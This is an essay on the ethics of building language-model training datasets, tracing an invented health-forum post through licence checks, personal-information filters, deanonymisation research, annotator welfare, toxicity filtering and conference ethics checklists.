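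Kandpal and colleagues give the lack of consent as one reason for their project, citing the sharp rise in 2023 in the number of websites blocking AI companies' crawlers. They acknowledge, though, that an open licence "does not necessarily imply that the rights holder has specifically contemplated" the training of language models. They fairly call their work a first step, but further steps in the same direction, such as better licence checks, would not achieve informed consent, because the checks would still cover only the copyright holder's permission.

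So far, the small amount of personal writing in these collections has limited the damage. Kandpal and colleagues report that the Common Pile contains few personal blogs, tutorials, or pieces about hobbies and sports, and suggest this may partly explain Comma's weak results on everyday situations. The Danish collection has little social media and a disproportionate amount of legal text. Builders who want better models will look for more of the missing text, much of which is people writing about their own lives and families.

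The invented health forum would pass the Common Pile's licence checks, and the collection would include the sister's diagnosis along with the rest of the forum's text. KL3M would probably exclude the forum, but only because crediting thousands of members is impractical.

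## Personal information in open text

Before training a model on the forum, the Common Pile's builders would run a program over it to remove personal information. If the member had posted a phone number, the program would probably replace it with a label. It would not remove the sister's diagnosis, because Kandpal and colleagues search only for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). They do this only for the filtered version they train on, and they release the main collection fairly raw. Other builders make similar choices, mostly because these are the kinds of personal information a program can find reliably.

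### How programs look for it

Pattern matching is the method of finding personal information that takes the least computation. Every email address has a name, an @ sign and a domain, so a programmer can write a rule that finds nearly all of them without analyzing what the text means. Such rules are fast enough for billions of documents, and anyone can read a rule to see why it flagged something.

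Numbers are harder to identify as personal information, because a string of ten digits may be a phone number, a part number or an ISBN. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) gives the example of 2147483647, the largest whole number that many computer programs can store. It looks like a phone number from Dallas, where 214 is an area code.

Names have no fixed form, so finding them takes a trained recogniser, a model that has learned from text in which people marked the names and places. It classifies each word partly by the words around it. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines a recogniser with patterns. Recognisers are much slower than patterns, and their accuracy depends on the text they were trained on. *PRvL* (2025), a study of tools for removing personal details, found that one trained on English did poorly on Spanish.

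A third option is to have a large language model read the whole text and check it for personal information. The French government does this on a site where people compare chatbots' answers. According to *compar:IA* (2026), a model checks every conversation before publication, and the team drops the whole conversation if the model detects personal information, which removes about 5% of the data. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) used a model to rewrite medical web pages with fictional personal details while keeping the medical content. It left the original pages in its data unchanged, noting that they were already public.

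### Precision and recall

Recall and precision measure how well each of these methods works. Recall is the share of real cases that the program finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are right.

Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 contain a phone number. A program correctly flags 90% of those 10,000 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
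|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a phone number | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Contains none | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 9,000 out of 28,800, or about 31%. More than two-thirds of the flags are wrong, although the program wrongly flags only one harmless document in fifty, because harmless documents outnumber those with phone numbers by 99 to 1. If the builders delete everything it flags, they lose 19,800 harmless documents and still publish 1,000 that contain phone numbers.

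Precision is much easier to measure than recall, since someone only has to read a sample of the text a program flagged. To measure recall, someone has to read the text it passed over, most of which contains no personal information. Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) did not measure recall in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* for this reason. They also checked the flags themselves, because paying strangers to do it would have spread people's details further. Because recall is so hard to measure, published counts seldom show how much personal information a program missed.

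Test sets with known answers partly fill this gap. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser that OpenAI released for anyone to use and that is small enough to run on a laptop. On a large set of artificial examples, its recall was 98% and its precision 94%. It found 92% of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "This is my home landline number", but 57% when the phrase came after the number and 32% when there was no phrase. In a similar test across languages, its recall was about 96% in English but only 72–82% in eleven others.

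The filter also did badly on a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions, the closest of these tests to the health forum. Its precision was 41% and its recall 80%. Part of the reason is that the set's creators marked only information about the person asking the question, so the filter lost points whenever it flagged information about anyone else. By that standard, hiding the sister's name would count as an error. After further training on a tenth of the set's training examples, the filter scored above 96% on a combined measure of precision and recall, presumably in part because it learned not to flag information about third parties.

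### Identified without a name

Suppose the member's post includes the words "My sister, the only vet in our village". The phrase contains no name or number, and every word in it is ordinary, so pattern matching can't detect it. But anyone from the village would know who has the illness, and a stranger could find out in a minute if another of the member's posts named the village.

A recogniser would probably let the sentence through too. OpenAI's filter is designed to keep context that isn't strongly tied to a person, and de Bourcy and colleagues found that it misses more details when the clue that explains them is further away in the text. On a forum, the clue may be in a different thread from three years earlier. A large language model might flag the sentence as risky because of the word "only", but it would still need the member's other posts and information about what a reader could look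 up.

Whether a phrase identifies someone depends on what the reader already knows, so no list of forbidden items can be complete. *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (2009) makes a similar point, noting that the term "personally identifiable information" has "no particular technical meaning". The 2023 audit by Subramani and colleagues ranks information by risk, and its top category covers anything that both singles a person out and reveals something sensitive about them. The sentence about the vet falls into that category once the post mentions her diagnosis. But Subramani and colleagues searched mainly for names and for strings such as card numbers, because a program can look for those.

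### What audits have found

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), one of the most careful recent audits, examined CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned web images that people have downloaded more than two million times. Its numbers don't carry over directly to text because it studied images with captions. In a random 0.1% sample of 12.8 million captioned images, the detection tool Presidio flagged names in about 1.3 million captions. Many of the flags were wrong, so the researchers used them only to choose what to inspect and counted only what they had confirmed by eye.

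Their count of résumés shows how much work this takes. A keyword search produced 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 would still download. After discarding fakes and illegible images, the researchers had 805 left. They matched 168 of these to a public profile or news report that shared at least three details, such as a job title and a graduation year. Scaling up suggests that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. The true number is probably higher, since the keywords would have missed some.

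The audit also found people who, like the sister, had their details shared by someone else. Some résumés gave the contact details of referees or the birth dates of the applicant's children. One caption gave the full name and medical condition of a child pictured unconscious in a hospital bed. The parents may have agreed to a news story, but that would not amount to consent to include the child in a dataset for training image models. CommonPool's builders had taken precautions, including running a program to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million faces.

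For text, the 2023 audit covered the Pile and C4, a collection of about 365 million web documents. Subramani and colleagues read the 100 documents in C4 with the most detections of personal information and found that 31 were lists of mobile numbers with their owners' full names, and eight were US voter lists with home addresses. Such lists are easy to find and delete, but about 98% of the documents with any detections had six or fewer, so in most cases the details are scattered through ordinary pages.

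The researchers also took random samples of flags and scored how closely each matched a real detail. Presidio averaged 99% for email addresses and 94% for phone numbers, but only 52% for names and 13% for credit-card numbers. It flagged about 1.4 billion names in C4, but given its low score for names, that total is very unreliable. Many of the correctly flagged names must also belong to politicians, athletes and people who died long ago.

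In the same year, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used patterns to estimate that C4 held 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers. RedPajama, a larger collection, held 35.2 million and 70.2 million respectively. In samples of 100 flags, at least 92% were right for both types in both collections. But a tool's precision on one collection is evidently a poor guide to its precision on another. When Subramani and colleagues ran the same patterns on the Pile for their 2026 audit, nearly all the phone numbers were false alarms, perhaps because the Pile is full of code and scientific papers. Their own stricter rules flagged 1.3 million phone numbers there. They estimate that about 278,000 of these were real, along with 12.6 million of the email addresses the rules flagged.

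Open text can also contain information that nobody meant to publish. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, reports that the firm Truffle Security counted about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in one month's archive from Common Crawl.

Outside audits of the openly licensed collections seem to be lacking, so the evidence comes from the people who built them. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), who built *Common Corpus*, and Gienapp and colleagues, who built the German Commons, both use Presidio and pattern matching to detect personal information.

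| Collection | What the builders remove | What they put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile (filtered version) | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses | A label for the type of detail |
| German Commons | The same, plus web addresses and bank and credit-card numbers | Generic substitutes |
| Common Corpus | The same as the Common Pile, plus web addresses and bank account numbers | Invented but realistic values |

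None of these collections removes names. FineWeb-2, a web collection with less strict licensing, removes less personal information than any of them. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on FineWeb-2, mentions the removal of only email and IP addresses and warns that names and phone numbers may remain.

There is good reason to keep names, since an encyclopedia or a court decision makes little sense without them, and a recogniser that is wrong about half the time would damage a great deal of text. But keeping them means that these filters do almost nothing for third parties. The filters even miss some phone numbers. Langlais and colleagues report that Presidio's standard settings caught 55–60% of the texts with a phone number and that their own added patterns raised this to 85%, which still leaves about one in seven. Langlais and colleagues deserve credit for publishing this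 figure, which most builders leave out.

### From a post back to its writer

The simplest way to trace a post is to search the web for its exact wording, but a researcher who avoids long quotations can still reveal who wrote it by adding a detail about the writer. *Embedding Privacy in Computational Social Science and Artificial Intelligence Research* (Jones, Zahrah and Nurse, 2024) describes a paper that prints a quotation beside the researchers' own estimate of where the writer lives. Together, the quotation and the estimate could identify the writer even if the post contains nothing identifying.

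People can also be identified by linking their accounts. Many use one username on several sites, so someone who is anonymous on a health forum may have posted a phone number under the same username when selling furniture elsewhere. *RedCaps* (2021), a dataset of Reddit pictures and captions, includes the username of everyone who posted them. Its documentation acknowledges that the usernames lead to profiles, some of which contain identifying information, but argues that this information was already public and is no easier to search in the dataset than on Reddit.

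Personal facts can link someone's accounts even when the usernames differ. Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and gender together singled out 87% of people in the United States. Later researchers matched anonymous film ratings from Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Those methods needed neat tables of data, and doing the same with ordinary posts took a skilled investigator hours.

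Language models have made it much cheaper to identify the people behind anonymous text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested models on 338 Hacker News users who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers but kept facts such as workplaces and interests. Models with web access correctly named 226 of the 338 users, or 67%, and about 90% of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

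A smaller test is closer to the forum case because it used a dataset published after identifying details were removed. Anthropic had released partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. The models named 11 of the 33 scientists they tried to identify, and the researchers judged nine of these names correct, though they could not confirm all of them. Matching was much harder when people wrote about little except films. In a test that matched Reddit users' activity across different film communities, the models found 2.8% of the true pairs when only 1% of matches were allowed to be wrong, while older methods found none.

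The Hacker News result probably overstates the danger to an average user, since people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same for other people. Even then, precision would fall, because there would be fewer correct names and just as many wrong ones. Precision was low in the phone-number example for the same reason. Wrong guesses can also harm people, for example when a stranger is named as the writer of a post about a family illness. The result comes from models of early 2026, and later ones are likely to be better at identifying people.

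An insurer, an abusive former partner or a journalist might well pay $4 to learn who wrote the forum post, though few people would pay even that to learn who wrote a film review.

### What trained models repeat

Personal information can also reach people who never see the dataset. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It mostly picks up general patterns, but it can also memorise a passage and repeat it word for word.

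The 2026 audit of the Pile tested this with Pythia, a family of models trained on that collection. Subramani and colleagues took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses that they had confirmed by hand, and prompted each model with up to 80 tokens of the text immediately before each one. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the 483 exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses. The smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. Some email addresses may have been predictable from a name and an employer in the preceding text, so some matches may not be due to memorization.

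The test for memorisation requires the original wording, and someone who has that wording can often find the address next to it. Memorisation matters more when the page has since gone offline or the training data is secret.

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues found that removing personal details before training reduces leaks of personal information but does not prevent them. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that removing some details may lead a model to memorise others that the filter missed. This is a better argument for improving filters than for abandoning them, because a model can't memorise a phone number that was never in its training data.

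### What the safeguards cost

Researchers usually start by removing names and usernames. This stops a casual reader from learning who wrote a post, and Jones and colleagues reasonably point out that partial protection is still worth having. The drawback depends on what replaces the username. If researchers give each member a fixed code, they can study whether someone's distress grows over time, but all of that member's posts stay linked for anyone who wants to build a profile. Using a new code for every post removes that link, but researchers can then no longer track a member's distress over time.

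Replacing personal details in the text also causes problems. A visible label shows readers that something is missing, but it makes the sentence unnatural, and a model may learn to write such labels. Common Corpus avoids this by using realistic values, but an invented phone number may belong to somebody, and readers can't tell which details are real.

Paraphrase works well for the few quotations that a paper prints. Hong and colleagues rewrote the captions they used as examples, deliberately changed some details, and checked that a search for the new wording didn't bring up the original. More teams should run this search, which takes minutes. Paraphrasing also means readers can no longer judge the evidence for themselves and have to trust that the researcher understood the slang or the sarcasm.

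Paraphrase is much less useful for a whole dataset. A distress detector trained on rewritten posts would learn how the rewriter describes distress, not how members do, with their spelling mistakes and unfinished sentences. Rewriting also leaves the facts in place. "My sister is the sole veterinary surgeon where we live" identifies her as surely as the original did. The models that Lermen and colleagues tested worked from summaries of people's writing, which suggests that hiding the exact wording gives little protection against this kind of matching. Changing the vet to a dentist would protect her better and do no harm in a study of distress, but it would spoil a study of how vets cope with illness.

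Researchers can also publish only the posts' identifiers, as Twitter once required. This keeps deleted posts out of later copies, but the dataset can then no longer be reproduced exactly. CommonPool similarly releases only links to its images. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample two years after the dataset's release, 21.4% of the links failed. Most failures had ordinary causes such as dead pages, but in about a fifth of them the website refused access. The captions for the missing images were still available because CommonPool's builders had included them in the release.

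An identifier also does nothing for anonymity, because it leads back to the exact post. If the forum team published a list of identifiers labelled "severely distressed", it would lead readers to the members concerned and, in this case, to the sister's diagnosis. Readers could also find the original of any listed post that the team had paraphrased in its paper. For material this sensitive, the team would do better to publish averages and a few well-disguised examples and keep the labelled posts on its own server, even though other researchers could then check much less of its work.

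## Annotators, researchers and offensive text

A team that keeps the labelled forum posts on its own server has still shown them to outsiders, because it paid annotators to read every post and judge how distressed its writer was.

### A second audience

The member wrote for patients and relatives who might offer advice, but annotators are paid to read the post, among many others, for signs of distress. The team has revealed no secret, since any annotator could have found the thread, but it has brought the post to people who would never have looked for it and asked them to draw conclusions about the writer's state of mind. Zaghouani (2026), in *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, looks back on a 2018 collection of social media posts for detecting depression in young Arabic speakers. The project had no answer to the question of what consent would cover inferring someone's mental health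 from their posts.

For the sister, the main danger is that an annotator recognises her. If three people label each post, as is common, at least three more people learn her diagnosis. The chance that one of them knows her is tiny if the team hires from a whole country, but it rises if the team hires people for their knowledge of a dialect or a place. That knowledge can matter, because Zaghouani found that Arabic speakers from different countries often disagreed about whether a statement was offensive, and outsiders may misread local slang. Someone from the next village may be the best judge of the member's post and also the most likely to know the only vet.

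Confidentiality terms can forbid annotators from copying or discussing the posts. Public posts would still be public, but the terms can cover what the team has added, such as the distress label or a file that gathers one member's forty posts. They would be difficult to enforce against an anonymous worker in another country.

Removing names also helps, though teams can miss some. In *STEMTOX*, Swain, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 6,300 memes from public pages of the website Imgflip. They stored nothing they thought could identify the people who posted the memes, and kept the posters' identities out of the annotators' spreadsheets. Even so, one of the most common tags in the dataset looks like a username.

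A team can also limit access by showing posts one at a time on a website that blocks downloads, and by closing annotators' accounts when the work ends. This makes copying harder, but an annotator can still remember a sentence and search for it. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024) describes how hostile readers of a dataset can search for the wording of replies by activists who argue against hate online, find the activists' accounts and attack them.

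### Conversations that were never public

Showing text to paid readers is a much bigger step when the text was private. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published in September by the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarise what each user seems to want, then rate several possible replies. One aim is to make the chatbot less likely to flatter people.

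The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier requests, which may include where the user lives. OpenAI first runs the conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, the recogniser that missed a fifth of the personal details in a set of invented medical consultations. The company acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote, so they evidently didn't expect a human reader. Cox also saw several real prompts, so some conversations had reached people other than the contractors despite the restriction on access.

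The argument from public access can't justify any of this, because no stranger could have read these conversations. A chatbot company can also ask for consent much more easily than the forum team can, since it can put the question on the screen before the user types anything. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Anthropic uses human review for users who switch on a setting, and that Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users about human readers, but pointed to a help page after the story appeared.

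Constantin argues that EU law had already settled OpenAI's duty to tell users. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that an organisation's duty to inform people applies before it passes their data on. The organisation must judge this duty from its own position, so it doesn't matter whether a contractor could identify the user. By the same reasoning, a European forum team should probably mention annotators in its privacy notice, even if it removes every username before annotation starts.

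People also tell chatbots about their relatives. A user who switches on human review consents only for themselves, not for a sister whose illness they describe.

### What annotators report

Harm to annotators is easier to study, because researchers can ask them about it. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had annotators at the AI company DeepMind judge whether text written by language models was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way likely to make someone leave a discussion. During the work, the annotators also said whether it harmed their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic language. Of the annotators, 30.2% answered "much more", 32.1% "a bit more" and 11.3% "less", while 26.4% saw no difference.

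In 2022 DeepMind asked a very similar question of people testing Sparrow, an experimental chatbot. In one task, annotators read conversations and judged whether Sparrow had broken a rule, such as a ban on insults. Of the 209 annotators, 13 (6.2%) reported a worse effect than from similar tasks. In another task, people tried to provoke Sparrow into breaking its rules, and they reported a worse effect in 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%).

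| | Toxicity study, 2021 | Sparrow rating task, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 50 contractors on Google's internal labelling platform | 209 UK residents with degrees, from a crowdsourcing website |
| Material | Machine-written text, up to 30% of it probably toxic | Conversations with a chatbot, judged against harmful and harmless kinds of rule |
| Time of the question | After the first 100 labels, then about every 2 hours 45 minutes | After each task that exposed them to harmful language |
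| Ways out | Could switch to other work or leave the task | Could skip a conversation after reading it |
| Worse effect than similar tasks | 62.3% | 6.2% |

Part of this tenfold gap probably comes from how the researchers counted. Welbl and colleagues asked most people several times and used each person's most negative answer, so a single bad report counts fully in the 2021 figure. Suppose an annotator has a 20% chance of reporting a worse effect on any one occasion. If the researchers ask five times and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one such report is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The true inflation is smaller because the same people tend to be upset each time, so real answers aren't independent.

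The Sparrow survey also let people answer that they had seen no harmful language. In the early trials of the provocation task, most gave this answer and so reported no harm from it. The organisers had set strict limits on how many examples of each type of harm annotators would see, and raised the limits only if nobody reported ill effects. The organisers were surprised by the difference from the earlier study. They suggested that mixing harmful with harmless material and letting people skip tasks had helped, though they hadn't tested this. The two groups of annotators also differed, and people who dislike such work may avoid it on a crowdsourcing website.

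I would therefore be wrong to treat either figure as the normal rate of harm.

Both come from one company, rest on people's own comparisons and concern machine-written text. An annotator on the health forum would read about real illness, and might find that harder or easier to read than a chatbot's insults. Comparable surveys from 2025 and 2026 seem to be scarce. Swain and colleagues' description of their safeguards is fairly detailed but includes no measure of how the annotators felt.

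### Limits on exposure

*Challenges and frontiers in abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Harris and colleagues, 2019) criticised the lack of support for researchers who handle abuse and offered guidelines. As Bonaldi and colleagues summarise them, a team should explain the social purpose of the work, limit annotation to three hours a day, schedule regular breaks and hold several meetings where people can raise problems. Bonaldi and colleagues say such precautions are enough to protect annotators' mental health, but the evidence doesn't justify that confidence, since nobody seems to have compared a three-hour daily limit with a limit of one or five hours.

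*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) compares offensive text to hazardous materials in a chemistry laboratory, which researchers handle under a safety protocol. The paper's protocol starts with a briefing on the likely risks. People should work in teams, so that nobody has to read everything, and have regular chances to talk, including anonymously. Programmers can build and test software on dummy text. The team should offer psychological support, or at least direct people to free services if it can't afford counsellors, and debrief everyone at the end.

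In the meme project, Swain and colleagues gave each annotator at most 50 memes a day and held a daily 15-minute well-being session. Even at a minute per meme, that is under an hour of exposure, well within the three-hour limit. But a daily cap spreads the work over more days without reducing the total. Twelve annotators shared 6,300 memes, and each meme needed three labels, so each person had to label 1,575 memes over at least 32 days. A second stage added about 1,200 more per person, all of them memes that most annotators had already judged toxic.

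Teams can reduce people's total exposure to offensive text by having them label fewer items. Kirk and colleagues suggest active learning, in which a program selects the examples it would learn most from and people label only those. A team can also use a language model for most of the labelling, as Berkane and colleagues did in their study of AI companions, although people still have to check a sample.

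Researchers face some of the same risks as annotators and a few of their own. Kirk and colleagues report that after one team published a paper on online misogyny, strangers abused the researchers by name, posted their personal details and complained to their funders. Offensive examples can also upset readers, so the guidance asks for a warning at least a page before the first one. It also suggests replacing slurs and the names of groups with placeholders. Placeholders work if the example is meant to show the structure of a sentence, but less well if readers need to judge whether the team labelled the sentence correctly.

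### The annotators' own consent

The forum team can ask its annotators for informed consent, but asking once at the start may not be enough. Annotators can judge a sample post fairly well, but it is much harder for them to predict how the thousandth will affect them, so the team should ask again as the work goes on. Letting annotators skip posts only partly helps, because they usually have to read a post to know that they want to skip it. One person in the Sparrow study pointed out that even being asked to consider a task could be distressing.

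Agreement also has to be voluntary, which depends largely on pay. Welbl and colleagues worked with contractors who were paid for their time and could move to tasks without toxic text, and some did leave. Someone who earns a few cents per label loses money with every post they skip. Students who label posts for their own supervisor may find it hard to refuse even if the supervisor says they can.

Annotators can't consent to material that nobody expected. Someone who agreed to mark the verbs in forum posts, for example, has not agreed to read a description of a suicide attempt. Kirk and colleagues distinguish offensive content that a team seeks out from offensive content that turns up in an unrelated project. The second kind is usually rarer, but the people who read it have had no warning.

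Letting annotators leave can also change the results. Kirk and colleagues cite a study in which men and political conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did. If the most distressed annotators leave first, the remaining labels will reflect the judgment of those the material bothers least. Researchers therefore have a reason to recruit replacements with similar backgrounds, but not to make leaving harder.

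It is less clear whether annotators are research subjects. The team interacts with them, so under the Common Rule their status depends on whether the team also collects information about them. The label "severely distressed" is information about the member, not the annotator, so an annotator who only supplies such labels is probably not a subject. A well-being survey does collect information about annotators, as does a study of how their labels vary with age or politics. An annotator may therefore become a research subject partway through the job, when given such a survey.

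This boundary has little to do with harm, because the posts are equally upsetting on either side of it. Kirk and colleagues prefer to count annotators as part of the research team, which would give them a say in how the work runs. They admit that, as well-resourced researchers at Western institutions, they can't claim to have centred their guidance on underpaid annotators' views. Being counted as part of the team would also do little for a contractor the researchers never meet. Zaghouani makes a more practical recommendation for mental health projects, which is that an ethics board approve the arrangements for annotators' well-being before annotation begins. This protects annotators whatever their formal status.

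Publishing the labels can put annotators in much the same position as the people who wrote the text. Zaghouani argues that a single majority label hides disagreement when, for example, 40% of people find a statement offensive and 60% do not, so teams should release each annotator's labels along with a summary of the annotators' backgrounds. This would show the disagreement more accurately, but it would also publish individual annotators' judgments on race, religion and sex, and colleagues could easily recognise someone in a group of twelve. Another team could then study those judgments without asking the annotators, on the grounds that the data was public.

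### Toxicity filters

Dataset builders can also try to remove offensive text before anyone reads it or trains a model on it. Google's Jigsaw unit trained one such filter, Perspective, on online comments that people had labelled, so the filter depends on earlier annotators. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. The builder chooses a threshold and deletes every text that scores above it.

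Welbl and colleagues tried several filtering thresholds on C4, a web collection in which auditors later found lists of names and phone numbers. They trained a model on each version and had it write 25 passages at a time without a prompt. They also tested how well each model followed long passages.

| Highest score kept | Share of documents kept | Chance of a toxic passage in 25 | Accuracy on long passages |
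|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 16% | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 34.9% |

The filters reduced toxic output, and human annotators confirmed the general trend. But the strictest filter deleted 78% of C4, while only 0.6% of C4's documents had a Perspective toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Nearly all the deleted text was therefore rated more likely harmless than toxic.

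The mistakes also affect some groups more than others. Perspective gave a score above 0.5 to 27.9% of a sample of tweets in African-American English, compared with 15.4% of tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. These figures alone don't prove the tool wrong, because nobody had checked the tweets by hand. However, when models continued tweets from each group, Perspective rated the continuations of the African-American English tweets as more toxic, while human annotators found little difference. That comparison used only 100 samples for each model and dialect.

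Words for identities cause a similar problem. They appear often in abusive comments, so a classifier can learn to treat them as signs of abuse. About 4% of the standard model's outputs that Perspective flagged contained the word "gay", compared with about 30% for the model trained on the most strictly filtered text. One of the researchers read 50 such passages and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear. The filtered models also became worse at predicting text about women and ethnic minorities than text about men and white Americans. These results date from 2021, and newer classifiers may make fewer such errors.

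Kirk and colleagues object that careless filtering can erase the experiences of marginalised people. Deleting every text that contains "sex" or "gay", for example, would remove much of what some communities write about sexual health. On the health forum, a filter might delete a gay patient's question about treatment but keep a politely worded insult about gay patients.

It is hard to say who has a complaint when a filter removes a community's posts. A member who never wanted their posts studied loses nothing and may be relieved. The group does lose, because a distress detector trained on few posts by gay patients will probably work less well for them. Individual consent can't resolve this, since it is reasonable for one member to want to be left out and for another to want people like them represented. A builder can at least read a sample of what the filter removed and publish how much it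 deleted from each dialect or community.

A filter can protect annotators without deleting anything. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective scores to limit probably toxic passages to 30% of what annotators saw. The forum team could use such scores to spread the worst posts among its annotators and put a warning on each post. The tool's errors would matter less than if it deleted posts, because a wrongly flagged post would stay in the dataset with an unnecessary warning.

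### Asking people who write abuse

Suppose someone replies to the member's post with a cruel joke about the sister's illness, and the team wants to include the reply in a study of harassment. Asking the writer's permission first would seem odd. Someone who publicly attacks another person without that person's consent has a weak claim to decide who may examine the attack. Requiring harassers' permission would also bias the sample, and contacting them could be dangerous, given what happened to the researchers who studied misogyny.

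But the team has to decide who counts as abusive before it can treat them differently, and that decision is unreliable. Welbl and colleagues found only moderate agreement among their annotators, who were unsure how to treat sarcasm, quoted insults and reclaimed slurs. A joke that looks cruel to an annotator may come from a patient with the same illness as its target. If a "hateful" label were enough for researchers to disregard someone's interests, they would most often disregard those of people whose dialect the classifier mislabels.

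Even people who write abuse have an interest in not being traced. A stupid remark at fifteen doesn't justify permanently and publicly linking someone's name to the word "hateful", and a searchable dataset could expose them to threats far worse than the original post. The most defensible position is probably that people who write abuse can't veto its study but are entitled to the same care over anonymity and accurate labels as anyone else. There is a stronger case for asking for consent when researchers want to publish one person's words at length and aren't sure the words were abusive.

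The target of the abuse has a better claim to be consulted than the person who wrote it. Reprinting the joke repeats it to a new audience, and even with the sister's name removed, readers may still identify her if the joke mentions the only vet in the village. A team can't infer from the post whether the target would want the abuse kept on record as evidence or removed.

An open licence doesn't affect any of these people's claims. The builders of the Common Pile checked the licences on its text but still removed some abusive material, because abusive text can be validly licensed. CC BY allows the forum team to republish the joke and by default requires it to credit the person who wrote it. Neither the sister nor the annotators who have to read the joke are parties to the licence.

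## What conferences ask and what authors answer

If an ethics review board exempts the forum study, conference reviewers may be the first outsiders to ask about the member and the sister. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and some of the largest now require an ethics checklist with every submission. A checklist could catch problems that the law allows, if the organisers ask the right teams the right questions.

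### NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced its checklist in 2021. The programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they wanted researchers to think about responsible practice early on. Most questions were about transparency, so researchers had to say whether they had discussed an issue, not whether they had solved it. Answering "no" was not a reason for rejection.

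In that first version, NeurIPS asked teams whether they had discussed "whether and how consent was obtained from people whose data" they were using or curating. It then asked whether they had discussed any personally identifiable information or offensive content in the data. The checklist put both questions under datasets, code and models, not under human subjects, so they applied to any team that reused a dataset or made a new one. NeurIPS (2021) also asked about personal information in its ethics guidelines.

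Neither is a separate question in the 2026 checklist. NeurIPS now mentions consent in one line of guidance, under a question about newly released datasets, models and code. A team that releases nothing new can answer "not applicable", so it no longer has to address consent when it reuses someone else's dataset. The guidance also now refers to people "whose asset is used" rather than people whose data a team uses. The member's copyright in the forum post is arguably an asset, but the sister has only her data in the post. This may just be loose drafting, but a literal reading would leave her out. For scraped data, NeurIPS tells researchers to state the source's copyright and terms of service and to describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images. Neither instruction covers personal information in text.

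The NeurIPS Code of Ethics is much stricter, and researchers must confirm in the checklist that they have read it and conform to it. Its rules on data cover publicly available datasets as well as internal ones (NeurIPS, 2026). Anyone who creates a dataset from real people's data should ask for their explicit consent or "explain why they were unable to do so". Researchers should also minimise the exposure of personal information unless the people concerned have given informed consent.

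This rule conflicts with premise 2, that researchers don't need to ask before studying anything the public can read. "The posts were public" doesn't explain why a team was unable to ask, since members of an open forum are often easier to contact. A team that says the forum's writers are children, or that most of the accounts are inactive, has at least given the right kind of explanation. But the Code doesn't define what makes an explanation good enough, and it requires institutional ethics review only for research with "direct interactions" between people and the researchers or their system. A team that downloads the forum archive can therefore decide for itself whether its explanation is good enough, unless a reviewer objects.

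Reviewers can object to a paper by flagging it for ethics review. In 2021, according to NeurIPS, they flagged 51 papers for privacy and security problems such as missing consent, and 28 for legal problems. The conference had received more than 9,400 submissions the year before, so if 2021 was similar, about one paper in 180 had a privacy flag. This could mean that problems were rare or that reviewers, who are mostly technical experts, seldom noticed them. Ethics reviewers could only comment, and the programme chairs rejected papers on ethical grounds only in extreme cases. The written rules now allow harsher penalties. The standing Code lets NeurIPS refuse to present work that violates it, and the 2026 handbook adds that the conference may revoke a paper's publication or inform the researchers' institutions.

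### ACL Rolling Review

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) runs peer review for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where many language researchers publish. ARR based its checklist partly on the NeurIPS checklist and partly on a proposal by Rogers and colleagues.

Rogers and colleagues argued in 2021 that conferences could not leave ethics to researchers' institutions. They cited a finding that fewer than 0.8% of language-processing studies since 2006 had sought a review board's approval, and that researchers rarely sought it for scraped or reused data. Boards also follow different national rules, and some lack the expertise to judge legal compliance. A shared checklist would set a minimum standard, and publishing the answers would show later teams why earlier ones had thought a dataset safe to use.

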